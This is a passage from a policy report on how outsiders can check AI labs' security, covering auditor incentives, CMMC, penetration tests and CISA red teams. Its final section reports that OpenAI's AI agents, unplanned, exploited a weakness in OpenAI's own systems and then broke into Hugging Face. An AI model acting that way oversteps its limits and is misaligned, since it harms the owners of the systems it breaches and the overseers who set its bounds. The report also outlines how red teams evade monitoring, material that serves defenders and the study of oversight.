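| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Some of these flaws were serious. No scanner detected that the shop sent sensitive information such as passwords without encryption, or that an attacker could inject commands into the database through the login pages. Scanners also certified the shop despite flaws they had found. All six detected that anybody on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should have meant failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. Five of the six let through at least one known flaw that should have made the shop fail.

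Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company might make more money than a strict one, because customers who keep failing may switch to a competitor. The test cannot show whether this motive explains the results. Some flaws are also hard to detect from outside, and four general website scanners the researchers tried missed most of the same ones.

The researchers also ran their own gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accepted cards and found that 86% had at least one disqualifying flaw. This figure depends heavily on one kind of flaw, since 63% of the sites loaded outside scripts without checking them for tampering. No site used the default database password. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a certification scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm this for each site.

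The study tested cheap automatic scans, not on-site audits by teams of experts, which are very different. It therefore gives little reason to think that a million-dollar audit of a lab would miss three-quarters of the problems. The difference between finding a flaw and refusing a certificate is more relevant, because a human auditor can also record a weakness, rate it "low" and give a clean opinion, particularly if the standard leaves room for judgement.

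The study's method applies to AI labs better than its numbers do. A lab could agree to let a supervisor plant a few harmless flaws, such as an unused account with access to a decoy copy of the weights, without telling the auditors. The share of these flaws that the auditors found would be direct evidence of how good their audits were. The flaws would have to change each time so that auditors could not learn what to look for. The card industry's council told the researchers that it keeps changing its own tests to stop scanning companies from learning the answers.

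The study also illustrates how little a remote check can cover. The most comprehensive of the industry's self-assessment questionnaires has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could automatically verify the answers to 31 of them. For most of the others, the bank has to trust the shop's answers unless someone inspects the shop in person.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

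In most industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues insist that the fee must not depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds continued while auditors were reviewing their accounts, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

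*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors, plants and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Some audits sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

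The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees.
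- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks on plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the accuracy of audits under both systems. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, while the engineers found only 19% there.

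Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules put 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

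Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limits, so those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports. The 0.21 figure is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if extreme readings are capped at the 99th percentile. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

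The Gujarat trial is unusually good evidence that auditors respond to how they are hired and paid. Many of the protections that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, such as accreditation and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, resemble safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat. They also propose finding other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the lab to pay. The trial supports that part of their plan more strongly. But Duflo and colleagues tested their changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, although the researchers had not randomised when the bonuses started.

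A similar central fund would be easy to set up for AI labs. The labs could pay into it, and an independent body could choose the auditors and set their fees. Repeating the auditor's work would be harder, because two competent security experts may disagree about whether a lab's monitoring is adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could still repeat the factual parts, such as counting the accounts that can access the model weights.

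Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a handful of frontier labs and few people qualified to audit them. Many of those people own shares in the labs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the lab they audit and make other team members disclose theirs. Random assignment helps less when there are only three candidates, but it would still stop a lab from dismissing an auditor it disliked.

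The plants also had reason to fear their regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. An honest audit of a lab would have less effect if nobody could act on a bad result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

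The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would each form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

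A company that breaks the promise faces no legal penalty either. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Breaking the promise could still embarrass a company, especially if the other five kept theirs.

It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine how well labs protect their model weights from theft. The accord's controls concern what models can do, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and whether they break into other systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes the December commitment to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A lab could meet that commitment with an audit that did not cover the security of its weights.

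Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could hire a demanding evaluator and another the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept the commitment. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work.

Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if rules required accreditation. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Their commercial interests are a reason to be careful about how much auditing they recommend, and about claims that only accredited firms can do it. These interests don't affect Desai's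 point about the missing definitions, which anyone can check against the accord.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Audit fees are a weak reason not to audit frontier labs. A $1 million audit would cost the hypothetical lab in the previous section 0.5% of what it spends on moving from low to high security effort. The lab could lose more from having its security engineers spend time with auditors instead of on their normal work. Small developers would struggle to pay even the fees, and Desai warns that expensive audits would leave gaps if those companies could not take part. Regulators could reasonably require less of companies whose models would do little harm if stolen.

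Confidentiality is a more serious problem. An auditor's notes on a lab's weaknesses would help a thief, and an audit firm that served several labs would hold such notes on all of them. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share very sensitive information during mergers, using isolated "clean rooms" and staff who stay out of related business decisions. Auditors could work at the lab on its own monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the system.

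These precautions should prevent most leaks to competitors. Confidentiality agreements would do much less against an intelligence service, which could recruit an auditor as easily as an employee. But a security auditor rarely needs a copy of the weights. The auditor can check who has access to them by inspecting account lists and logs on site, without taking anything away. The risk increases at AAL-3, where auditors would have full access to every model for years. Greater confidence in the lab would therefore come with more people whom a spy could target.

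Critics also fear that audits will become box-ticking, and Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope when they find something suspicious, and try to break controls as well as read about them. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" like the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

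Supervising auditors may not be enough on its own. The payment-card council tested and approved scanning companies, yet those companies still certified a shop with many security vulnerabilities. Gujarat's regulator could ban dishonest auditors, but false reports were routine until someone began repeating the measurements and the auditors were no longer paid by the plants. Whoever supervises the auditors of AI labs would therefore need the staff and access to redo part of the audit inside a lab.

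Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to audits by the government itself, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests instead that a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

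## Government assessment of contractors: facility clearance and CMMC

The US government already checks the security of thousands of private companies because they hold its information. A facility clearance is a finding that a company may hold classified information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, covers sensitive but unclassified information held by defence contractors. Companies accept these checks as a condition of government work.

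### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company can apply for a clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors it and shows that it needs classified information for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates the company.

Part of the investigation concerns foreign influence. The company must disclose its foreign shareholders, any directors who are not US citizens, its foreign debts and its income from abroad. Foreign money does not automatically rule a company out. If the stake is small, the board may only have to pass a resolution keeping the investor away from classified matters. If a foreign parent controls the company, DCSA may require a proxy agreement, under which US citizens approved by the government exercise the parent's voting rights. This review matters for AI labs because OpenAI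 and Anthropic have both taken investment from Gulf state funds.

The company's most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for countering insider threats must also obtain personal clearances, which are open only to US citizens. The company signs an agreement that lets the government inspect it. DCSA staff then visit periodically to interview employees and examine records, computer systems and storage. They rate the company on a five-step scale from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". A company that leaves serious problems unfixed can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

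Unlike a company that hires a private auditor, a cleared contractor does not choose its inspector, pay the fee or negotiate the scope. But DCSA inspects how contractors protect classified information, and some cleared companies keep none on their own premises because their staff use it at government sites. If a lab announced a facility clearance, outsiders would learn something about its owners and senior managers, but perhaps nothing about the computers that store its model weights.

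### The three levels of CMMC

CMMC has three levels. The level a contractor needs depends on how sensitive the information it handles is.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | An accredited private firm, or the contractor for some contracts | Every three years |
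| 3 | Controlled unclassified information in the most sensitive programmes | 134 | A defence department team | Every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from a government standard called NIST SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so its score can fall far below zero. SecurityMetrics, which sells compliance services, explains in its *CMMC Compliance Roadmap* that a contractor with some gaps at Level 2 can promise to close them within 180 days.

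The department expected about 37% of its contractors to need Level 2, according to *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Private firms would assess nearly all of these, and only 2% of all the department's contractors could assess themselves at that level.

The department planned to phase in the scheme. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and requires self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 was to make private assessments a general condition of Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026, and the government's Level 3 assessments were to follow a year later. But on 13 July 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), kept the self-assessments and provided for "select government-led assessments"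 during a 60-day review.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. These included a possible narrower restart of Phase 2, according to *CMMC Pause*, an account of the reporting by the security company Hive Systems. By the end of October, the department had not approved a restart or a new deadline.

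### Why the department stopped trusting contractors' own scores

Before CMMC, defence contractors mostly vouched for their own security. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently implement the required controls. Mitch and colleagues recount that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and some did a poor job of managing known software flaws or protecting sensitive information. The department announced CMMC the next year.

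The health department also relied mainly on organisations' own assessments in the early years of its security rules for patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

A contractor's reported score can be far too high. One contractor that settled a fraud case with the Justice Department in 2025 had reported 104 points out of 110, but a consultant it hired later calculated the score as −142. This case is extreme, and prosecutors choose cases because something has gone wrong, so it does not show how much reported scores usually differ from assessed ones. The 2019 audit is better evidence that the problem was common, but it did not compare the two kinds of score.

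Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high, while some contractors doubted that their scores were accurate. A regulator who saw only the scores would conclude that security was improving.

Outside assessors can also find problems that an honest company has missed. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, cites industry reports that private CMMC assessments had uncovered previously unknown violations of export-control rules. The suspension therefore removes a way to find such problems as well as a deterrent to lying. It leaves the annual affirmation as the main means of enforcement, backed by the threat of a fraud suit against a company that signs a false one.

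### Too few assessors

The defence department attributed the suspension mainly to the cost to small companies and a shortage of assessors. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there were too few assessors to do all the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had reported in May that there were only around 100 assessors and that experts thought the scheme needed thousands.

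When the department designed the programme, it expected about 76,600 companies to need a private assessment every three years. If 100 assessment firms shared the work equally, each would have to complete about 255 a year, or roughly one every working day. The phases would have spread out the early demand, but no plausible schedule could have made up for a shortage of firms this large. In its March 2026 report *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, GAO, Congress's audit office, had already urged the department to address outside factors that could impede the programme.

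The cost argument is weaker because it mixes the cost of checking security with the cost of having it. Fuentes and colleagues cite the department's estimate of about $105,000 for a private assessment. They put the first-year cost of meeting the underlying standard at $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. The assessment is therefore about 41% of a small company's first-year bill and 16% of a larger company's. Contracts already required the rest of this spending.

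Contractors' responses to the department's review also suggest that assessments were only part of the burden. According to Hive Systems, internal summaries of 997 responses frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some respondents also complained about assessment fees. A company that promises compliance but would leave the market rather than have it checked may never have complied.

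The suspension still had considerable support. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes Davies as saying that more than half of respondents favoured a pause and some reform. Davies also said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the department wanted to move from occasional assessments to continuous ones. She has a point, since a company can pass an assessment in January and create a dangerous new account in February. But until the department has a continuous system, it is relying on contractors' own assurances in place of an outside check every three years.

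Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB accredits the private assessors, so its own role depends on keeping private assessments. It defends the use of private firms but supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

Assessing frontier labs would require far fewer people. Even if each lab needed a team of 20 for several months, a few dozen specialists could cover the five or so leading companies. But those specialists would have to understand both large computing clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and labs could offer them much higher pay.

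### RAND's comparison of security regimes

CMMC is one of several American regimes meant to make companies protect something more carefully than they otherwise would. Mitch and colleagues studied such regimes in industries including chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health care and payment cards. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

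They found regimes worked less well when they lacked staff, clear requirements, independent checks or means of enforcement. The health-records regulator is responsible for more than a million organisations and at one point had 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000 organisations. A federal scheme for approving cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

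Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern the security of AI labs:

| Option | Labs covered | Checks | Security they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections, incident and quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests, whistleblower reports | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs that want to sell to the government | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic third-party audits | Medium |
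| Industry certification | Labs that volunteer | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic third-party audits | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Labs that choose to cooperate | No compulsory checks | Low |

Federal authorisation and industry certification involve the same checks. They differ mainly in what a lab would lose by failing: access to federal customers under the first, and a certificate under the second. Government enforcement would require a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department, but a lab could not avoid it by giving up a contract. Under self-regulation, the government could still help by sharing intelligence, developing standards and giving labs access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programmes.

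The ratings are informed judgements, and no one has measured how well the options would work. Mitch and colleagues say they could not firmly conclude which approach produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well companies in existing regimes withstand attacks. Their evidence on compliance is stronger. In both defence and health care, outside audits found failures that self-assessments had missed, which is a good reason to prefer any of the first three options to the fourth if the aim is to verify labs' claims.

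### How well these schemes fit AI labs

CMMC applies to information that the government gives a contractor or that the contractor produces for it. Model weights are normally the lab's own property, so they fall outside the scheme unless a contract includes them. A lab could keep the government's files on a small separate network, have only that network assessed, and pass Level 2 while its weights were poorly protected elsewhere.

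The government could write contracts that also cover the weights, but its leverage would depend on how much a lab wanted the work. In 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That would cover the extra cost of high security effort for only one year at the hypothetical lab described earlier. A lab might reasonably refuse a contract that required it to slow down all its research, whereas a specialised defence contractor may have no customer other than the government.

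CMMC's lower levels are also designed to stop weaker attackers. Level 1 consists of basic precautions, and Level 2 is a general standard for keeping unclassified information confidential. Neither is designed to stop a major intelligence service that makes one company a priority. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to counter skilled, well-funded attackers, including states, who persist for months. The department expected only about 1,500 companies to need that level, and it has suspended those assessments too. Even passing Level 3 would not show that a lab had reached RAND's SL4, because the two scales use different requirements and CMMC was not designed to protect files as valuable as frontier model weights.

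The rules for classified information are much closer to what is needed to defend against a state. They can require information to be kept on isolated networks in guarded rooms, with access only for people who have been vetted and need it for their work. A lab could hardly serve a model to the public from such a network, so the rules would be more practical for an unreleased model or a master copy of the weights. Even then, isolation would slow down researchers who needed to change the model.

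Many employees of AI labs are foreign nationals, who normally can't get a security clearance. The government can grant them limited access to classified information, but only in rare cases. A lab that applied clearance rules to everyone working on its models would therefore lose many researchers or have to move them to other projects, and some might join foreign competitors.

A lab could do less damage with a narrower rule that requires the strictest vetting only for administrators who can export the model's weights or change the access controls. That group might be small enough to staff with people who can get clearances. Most researchers need to run experiments on the model, but many can do that through controlled tools without being able to copy its weights. Citizenship alone is a poor test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history,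 were US citizens with high-level clearances.

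## Penetration tests and who is able to run them

An assessor can confirm that a lab has every protection on a list without learning whether those protections would stop a thief. The direct way to find out is to let someone try to break in. These tests range from cheap automated scans to months-long simulations of an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

### Scans, tests, red teams and bug bounties

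| Exercise | What happens | What it can reveal about effort |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program compares a lab's systems with a list of known flaws | Whether the lab fixes flaws that attackers already know about |
| Penetration test | Specialists spend days or weeks trying to break into agreed systems | Whether those systems resist skilled people, and whether the lab repaired what earlier testers found |
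| Red-team exercise | A group imitates a particular attacker and pursues a goal by any permitted route, usually without warning the defenders | Whether staff notice an intruder and act |
| Bug bounty | The lab offers to pay outsiders who report flaws | How quickly the lab repairs flaws and how much it will pay to hear of them |

A lab could pass a scan after a week of tidying up. A red-team exercise is much harder to prepare for, because the defenders don't know when it will come and have to stay alert all year. A second penetration test is often better evidence of a lab's effort than the first. Even a careful lab has flaws it doesn't know about, but if the testers return after six months and find the same ones, managers have chosen not to pay for the repairs.

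Bug bounties are the hardest to interpret. A year with few reports may mean that the lab has few flaws or that few people looked. Some bounties also have little to do with theft. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for reports of ways to misuse its products, alongside its existing bounty for security flaws.

### What a failed intrusion proves

Suppose a tester has the same chance *p* of getting in on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

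*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failed attempts in a row | Upper bound on the tester's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A tester who usually succeeds could therefore still fail three times. Ten failures would be stronger evidence, but ten three-month exercises run one after another would take two and a half years, and the lab's systems would change in the meantime. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because a returning team tends to repeat what it knows, so the evidence is weaker than the table suggests.

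The bound applies only to attackers like the tester. Ten failures by consultants with two weeks each say nothing about an intelligence service.

Failed break-in attempts are much better evidence about a lab's effort than successful ones. In the earlier invented example, testers broke into 90% of low-effort labs and 40% of high-effort ones, so a failed test is six times as likely at a high-effort lab. A regulator who began with even odds would be 86% sure of high effort after one failure and more than 99% sure after three independent ones. A successful break-in would lower the regulator's confidence only from 50% to 31%. A state could still steal from a lab that was trying hard.

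This reasoning holds only if the regulator hears about every test. If a low-effort lab hires three teams and publishes only the best result, its chance of having at least one failed intrusion to report rises from 10% to 27%. With ten teams, the chance is 65%. A lab's announcement that testers could not get in is weak evidence of good security unless the lab also discloses how many teams tried.

### What CISA's red teams found

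The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the US government's civilian networks and the country's infrastructure. It occasionally publishes accounts of its red-team exercises without naming the targets.

In 2023 a CISA team imitated a state attacker inside a large federal agency without telling the agency's defenders. After five months, CISA notified the agency's security centre, which did not appear to be investigating the intrusion. The agency's security software had caught some of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd activity without informing the security centre. When a fault in the team's software produced 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, the agency's monitoring tools did not flag it. AI labs rely on similar monitoring to detect someone copying their model weights.

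The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams with familiar habits. CISA's team worked differently and got past nearly all of their alarms. A lab that hires the same testing firm every year could likewise become good at catching that firm. A regulator could reduce this problem by changing the testers.

The 2024 report *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month exercise in which CISA's team tried to break into an infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. The first attempt failed because of a protection the team had not known about. The team kept looking and got in through something that an earlier security test had apparently left behind. About two weeks later it could reach nearly every Windows computer in the organisation, though it never found a way to the network that ran the physical equipment. Testers on a two-week contract might have stopped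 after the first failure and written a favourable report.

The organisation's security staff had already identified one of the weaknesses that the team found, but its leaders had given the repair a low priority. CISA learned this by working with people inside the organisation, and could not have learned it from the break-in alone. Giving a known weakness low priority is much stronger evidence of low effort than a break-in by skilled testers.

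In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simultaneous red-team exercises, which used nearly identical methods on two organisations. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, reports that the team eventually gained full control of both networks. A regulator who recorded only whether the testers succeeded would have rated the two organisations the same.

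*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that staff at a government organisation received alerts about the intrusion but did not respond, partly because thousands of false alarms obscured them. At a water utility, by contrast, defenders isolated the three affected computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The exercise could continue only because insiders gave the testers the access they would have had if undetected. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, not to a bigger budget. But the testers still reached every employee's cloud email, so fast detection in one part of the organisation had not protected another.

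CISA had earlier gained lasting access to several sites of a large infrastructure organisation with mature security (CISA, 2023). Its teams got into all five organisations in these accounts, but this doesn't show how often they succeed in general, because CISA has published few exercises and private organisations volunteer for them.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron, a small Indian firm, carried out the most revealing public test of a frontier lab's defences when it broke into OpenAI. CBS News reported the break-in on 22 September 2026, and *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) dates it to late July. Three researchers reached an internal code repository in less than 72 hours. According to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), they avoided viewing sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code.

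A lab may protect its model weights far better than its code repositories, so reaching a repository does not show that an attacker could reach the weights. The researchers stopped once they had proved their point, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further they could have gone. Still, three people got that far in three days, which is worrying because a state could assign a hundred people for a year.

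Although its defences were less impressive, OpenAI responded quickly, fixing its part of the problem about 14 hours after receiving the report. The federal agency in CISA's 2023 exercise took more than two weeks to install an available patch after learning that it needed one. The two fixes may not have been equally difficult, but a regulator could reasonably ask every lab how long it takes to fix security problems.

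The researchers had combined a flaw at OpenAI with one in software from an outside supplier, Discourse, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the company had raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 the year before. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the award recognised the flaw on its own side, "not the actions against Discourse". A company has good reason not to pay people for attacking its suppliers, but intelligence services combine flaws in this way, and the payment is a poor measure of how far the combination could take them.

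The case also shows how quickly a failed test can go out of date. With Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers could not build a reliable tool for one step of the break-in. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working one overnight.

### Compulsory tests for banks

European financial regulators already require tests that imitate particular attackers. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies chosen by their regulators to undergo a "threat-led" penetration test, normally at least every three years.

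Researchers first study who would be likely to attack the bank, what those attackers would want and how they usually work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the live systems behind the bank's important services. The EU's rules require this phase to last at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, and it can stop the testers if something goes wrong. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank gives its supervisor a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

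The bank usually hires and pays the testers, as Gujarat's polluting plants hired their auditors. But the EU's authorities approve the scope and follow the test, and the largest banks may not use their own employees as testers. The final certificate confirms that the bank ran the test properly, not that its defences held. Supervisors focus on whether the bank fixes what the testers found. A bank therefore has less reason to look for lenient testers than it would if failure brought a $280 million fine, but it also has less reason to strengthen its defences beforehand.

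A regulator could adapt this model for AI labs. Testers might try to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights and with the same protection. The size matters because limits on outbound traffic mainly hinder the theft of large files. There is no agreed way to run such a test yet. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures RAND proposed for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance and standards. Simulated weight theft, whether by people or by software, was among the measures without a detailed standard. Two firms could therefore sell labs very different tests under the same name.

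### Who can imitate a state

Mitch and colleagues recommend that government red teams, such as those of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, help test AI labs. They also suggest "purple" teams, in which attackers and defenders work together.

| Tester | Clearance | Skill | Legal authority over a private lab | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | High-level clearances are standard | First-hand experience of spying on foreign networks | Needs the lab's consent | Large, but military and intelligence work comes first |
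| CISA | Many staff have clearances | Long exercises that imitate states | Only on request | Small, and uncertain since contractors left in 2025 |
| US national laboratories | Many staff have clearances for nuclear secrets | Hardware, industrial systems and nuclear security | By contract | Shared with energy and weapons programmes |
| Britain's GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre | High-level clearances are standard | Experience of both spying and defence | Need the lab's consent | They leave most routine testing to approved companies |
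| Private firms | Varies; some employ former intelligence officers | Strong on ordinary attacks, less knowledge of secret methods | By contract | The largest pool, with many other clients |

CISA is allowed to look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems with or without warning. It has no such power over private companies, so a lab decides whether and when CISA tests it. US nuclear plants, by contrast, cannot refuse their regulator's mock armed attacks. Even a lab's consent may not be enough, because labs often keep weights on computers that belong to cloud companies, which would also have to agree to a test.

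The NSA comes closest to a hostile intelligence service in skill, but it would probably hold back its best tools. A secret flaw in common software may be more useful to the agency for spying than for testing a lab, and using the flaw in a test risks exposing it. Government testers also couldn't lawfully threaten an engineer's family, and few would bribe an engineer.

Testers can get around much of this by starting inside the network, as CISA did at the water utility after the defenders had shut its team out. At a lab, the testers could receive an ordinary researcher's account, as if a spy had recruited the researcher, or control of one server, as if a state had used a secret flaw. They would then try to reach the decoy weights. This test would show what could happen after a state gained that first foothold, but not how likely a state is to gain it. A good private firm could run the test without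 secret tools.

Government agencies would still have an advantage in choosing the scenarios, because they know more about which states are targeting labs and how. That knowledge can be hard to share. Mitch and colleagues point out that clearances would let some lab employees receive classified intelligence but would limit whom they could tell, and that newer labs may lack the secure rooms needed to handle it. A government team might therefore find a serious weakness but be able to explain it to only a few people, not all of them the engineers responsible for fixing it. Unclassified summaries would help but would leave out some detail.

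Staffing is the main difficulty with relying on CISA. Starks recalls that contractors, including red-team members, left in 2025, although CISA said it had not laid off its red team. Even a few exercises at AI labs, each lasting several months, would occupy skilled people who could otherwise test hospitals or water utilities. Private firms have more people but also more conflicts of interest. For example, Google owns Mandiant, one of the best-known security consultancies, and Google's competitors might not welcome Mandiant's testers.

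### Government tests of models

Governments already test frontier models, but these tests mostly measure what the models can do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a voluntary American framework, ordered in June 2026 and completed by August, for measuring whether models can carry out cyberattacks. A lab could truthfully announce that the government had tested its latest model even if no official had tried to break into its network. The results still help in deciding how much protection a model needs.

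### AI agents as testers

AI could make skilled testing much less scarce. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, suggests using models as "friendly attackers" that find flaws before criminals do. Hacktron's overnight success illustrates how much time an AI model can save.

Trent objects that the headlines gave Claude too much credit, because people chose the target and found the route, and the model helped to write one tool. That is a fair account of Hacktron's work, but other agents have since reportedly done more of the job themselves. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents worked together to find and exploit a weakness in the infrastructure for the company's cybersecurity tests, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform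 for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not planned either break-in, so the first was in effect an accidental penetration test of its own systems.

Agents could also make repeated testing affordable. Few labs would pay for 59 human red-team exercises, whereas running an agent 59 times might cost little. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so 59 failed attacks by the same agent may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Testers would learn more by using models from several developers and giving them different starting points.

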